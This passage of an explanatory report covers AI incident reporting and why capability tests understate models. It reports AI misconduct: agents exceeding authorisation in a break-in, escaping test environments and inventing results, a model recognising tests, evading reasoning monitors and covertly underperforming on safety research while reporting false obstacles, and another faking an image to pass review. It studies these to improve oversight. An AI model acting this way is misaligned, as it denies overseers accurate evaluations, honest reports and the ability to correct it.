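The code of practice lets companies put similar serious incidents in one report, but each must already be serious on its own, so this reduces paperwork without getting more incidents reported. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. The paper says the guidance assumes one system and one occurrence, whereas pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market pushed prices up by reacting to each other.

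Aggregation is harder for AI than for banking. Regulators can add up costs in euros, but there is no agreed way to add up distress or humiliation. They also have to decide what counts as the same cause. A software bug is fairly specific, but if "the model can write persuasively" counts as a cause, almost every case of AI-generated propaganda belongs to a single incident.

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal rate and reporting unusual increases, much as banks do with fraud losses. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure does not show how many people the chatbot harmed, since many would have had these problems anyway. A sudden rise would be more informative, just as excess deaths after a storm are more informative than total deaths. But a rate that was too high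 from the start would not trigger a report, and developers hold most of the data needed to decide what is normal.

### The case for waiting for harm

Companies that face fines need to know in advance what they must report, and a death or a destroyed building is relatively easy to establish. Harm-based rules also keep the number of reports manageable. ABC Color reported that outside researchers attributed the edits on the German wiki to 3,103 agents. A regulator that received a report on every agent that broke a rule could easily miss the few that mattered.

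The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. That could describe many ordinary test sessions, which is a strong argument against requiring a report of every near miss. As a compromise, companies track near misses themselves and include relevant patterns when they report a serious incident.

The argument is much weaker against a short list of specific events, like the diseases that countries must always report to the WHO. The theft of a model's weights is at least as easy to define as "serious harm to a person's health", and the developer is much more likely to learn of the theft than of an injury it later causes. Such thefts should also be too rare to overwhelm anyone with reports. Under the threshold formula, even a small chance of serious misuse would justify a confidential report.

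Waiting for harm also works only if someone connects the harm to the model. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see a dangerous event but often not its consequences, while hospitals or police may see the consequences without knowing about the event. A confirmed-harm trigger may then never apply, even after people have died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Under a rule that requires harm, reports can warn of further cases only if someone recognises what caused the first.

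### METR's proposal for logs and investigations

Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, wants developers to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

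Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents might have done worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the training that encouraged the behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner.

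A log of this kind records incidents whether or not they caused harm. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or inventing results. Few of these would likely meet a legal definition that requires death, injury or serious damage, but a log would let investigators check whether they had a common cause.

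The proposal does not specify who decides which incidents are serious enough to investigate. If the developer decides, it may rate an incident too low, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, and the incident may then get no outside scrutiny. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports and an independent investigative agency to uncover facts not apparent when a company files its report. An agency that could choose its own cases from the full log would not have to rely on the developer's first rating.

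## AI capability tests as lower bounds

Before releasing an AI model, developers judge how dangerous it could be mainly by testing it on tasks such as finding software flaws. A high enough score triggers stricter safeguards, so a score that understates the model's abilities can leave a dangerous model without them.

Evaluators often treat these scores as lower bounds, by the following argument:

1. A test shows what a model did with particular tools, prompts and a particular computing budget.
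2. Better conditions can only reveal more, because they cannot undo what the model has already done.
3. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound on the model's true capability.

If s(c) is the model's average score under conditions c, and its capability is the best average it could reach under any conditions, then

capability = max s(c) ≥ s(c)

The second premise can hold even if some changes lower the score, because testers can undo them, for example by removing a confusing tool. Luck is more of a problem, since a model that solves 5 out of 10 tasks in one test might average only 3. The lower bound applies to the average score, so a small test establishes it only roughly.

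*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. With an improved version of the software, the same model succeeded in all 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

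### Larger computing budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) an AI agent may process during a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute raised this limit on its hacking tests. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, which many attackers could afford.

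AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how more compute affects a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would take to do the task.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

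An evaluator using the smaller computing budget would underestimate the time horizon of frontier models by a factor of seven. The evaluator would also underestimate the rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI examined 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

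More computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software tasks. MIRI, a US research institute focused on AI risk, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance eventually levelled off in every period it examined. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau up to 100 million tokens, and the last tenfold increase brought gains of up to 59 percent.

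Evaluators can get some idea of how far a test understates an AI's capability by plotting its scores against the computing budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the true capability may be much higher. If it has levelled off, more computing will probably add little, though better tools might still raise the score.

After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI described it as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems by itself, much as the IAEA recommends describing an unclear accident as "at least Level 3". The model failed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. The failure was therefore poor evidence that it could not attack such equipment.

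### Tests with no room left

Tests also saturate, as seismometers do. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. On the test's hardest level, Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on that level, however much better it is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments, and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI acknowledged that these scores had reached the limit of what the tests could measure. The hacking score matters most for safety, because once a model scores 100 percent, no one can use the test to decide whether a newer model needs stronger safeguards.

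Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one. In Epoch's MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Such tests can measure higher levels of capability but cost more to run.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

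Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognized that it was being tested. According to Transformer, an AI news site, Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, thought this made its own results less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi reports that OpenAI found still more signs of test recognition in the next version.

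Tests of a model's conduct, like tests of its ability, can produce underestimates. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, it will misbehave less often in tests than in ordinary use. Reading the model's reasoning only partly corrects for this. OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning, though mainly from tests that instructed the model to try.

A model can also perform below its capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist, mostly on safety research. To check, they built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation differed so that one task looked like safety research and the other like AI capabilities research.

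Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI then excluded several kinds of session to see what explained the difference:

| Sessions excluded | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a stated decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also those with any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

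The last row links the shortfall to ethical doubts but does not prove that they caused it, because sessions with doubts may differ from the rest in other ways. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release. It thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, according to Zvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

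Whatever the motive, a tester who used only the safety version would have recorded 10 percent for a model that could manage at least 16 percent. Tests of dangerous abilities often involve work that looks just as questionable, such as writing software that exploits a flaw. Those tests could plausibly underestimate a model in a similar way, though OpenAI's experiment did not measure this.

Safety filters can lower scores too. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found filters reduced some models' scores on hacking, biology and alignment tasks. Such scores may be accurate for paying customers, but someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the filters.

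### Scores that are too high

A score is a lower bound on an ability only if the model earned it by using that ability. This fails when test questions and their answers have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of new problems of a certain kind, and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 problems on a test. Its expected score is:

30 + (0.40 × 70) = 58 percent

The model did answer 58 questions correctly, but it would answer only 40 percent of new questions correctly. Developers can inflate scores without any leak by training a model on problems that closely resemble the test.

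Models can also cheat, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether a client would accept a model's work on each of 240 real freelance projects. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still flawed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the flaws. When the organisers tried using AI judges instead, the judges' score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high.

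Even a genuine score may reveal little about how well a model does other work. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Later that month, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's own staff do, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

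An earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), offers some explanation. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, gave them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities, the same error AISI warns human evaluators about.

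Epoch's results are consistent with the lower-bound argument, because the work scores are lower bounds too, and better elicitation might raise them. Epoch also removed a chart-making task once a model could usually do it, so the remaining tasks are partly ones that AI still fails. But the results do show that high scores on one set of tests do not guarantee competent work elsewhere. In February, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) had given one reason: benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike most jobs.

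### From a score to a danger

A genuine score sets a minimum for how well a model can do on that test. How dangerous the model is in the world depends on further assumptions, which can make the estimate too high or too low. A model that defeats a weakly defended practice network may fail against a company whose security staff respond. On the other hand, a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

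1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

Twenty runs at $10 each would cost $200. An attacker may need only one of them to succeed, though an employer would reject a worker who failed 19 times out of 20.

A model that does poorly at office work may still be capable of hacking. In the same month that no model met Epoch's staff standard, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

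### Safeguards before confirmation

Developers can allow for tests that underestimate capability by setting a safety margin, which means acting at a measured level below the one they consider dangerous. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and its tests understate time horizons by a factor of up to seven. It should then act when the measured horizon reaches about 6 hours (40 ÷ 7). The margin needs regular review because newer models gain more from extra computing, so a factor based on last year's models may be too small.

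Developers can also apply safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, a model needed stricter protections, called ASL-3, once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, though it had not established that the model could do it. The company therefore added filters against weapons-related requests and made the model's weights harder to steal. It described the decision as precautionary and provisional.

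This rating assumed the worst case, which suits measures that are reversible and impose little burden. The filters may have obstructed some legitimate biologists, but Anthropic could relax them if later tests were reassuring, while an attack would be irreversible. The company still relied on its tests to rule out the need for the next level of protections, so the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities remained at that higher threshold.

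In 2026, OpenAI delayed some training as a precaution, but only after a real attack. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in, while the company tightened its network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs until it had set stricter safety requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. Nobody had shown that those larger runs would be dangerous.

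Outsiders can judge how close a model is to a threshold only if they know where the threshold is. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.
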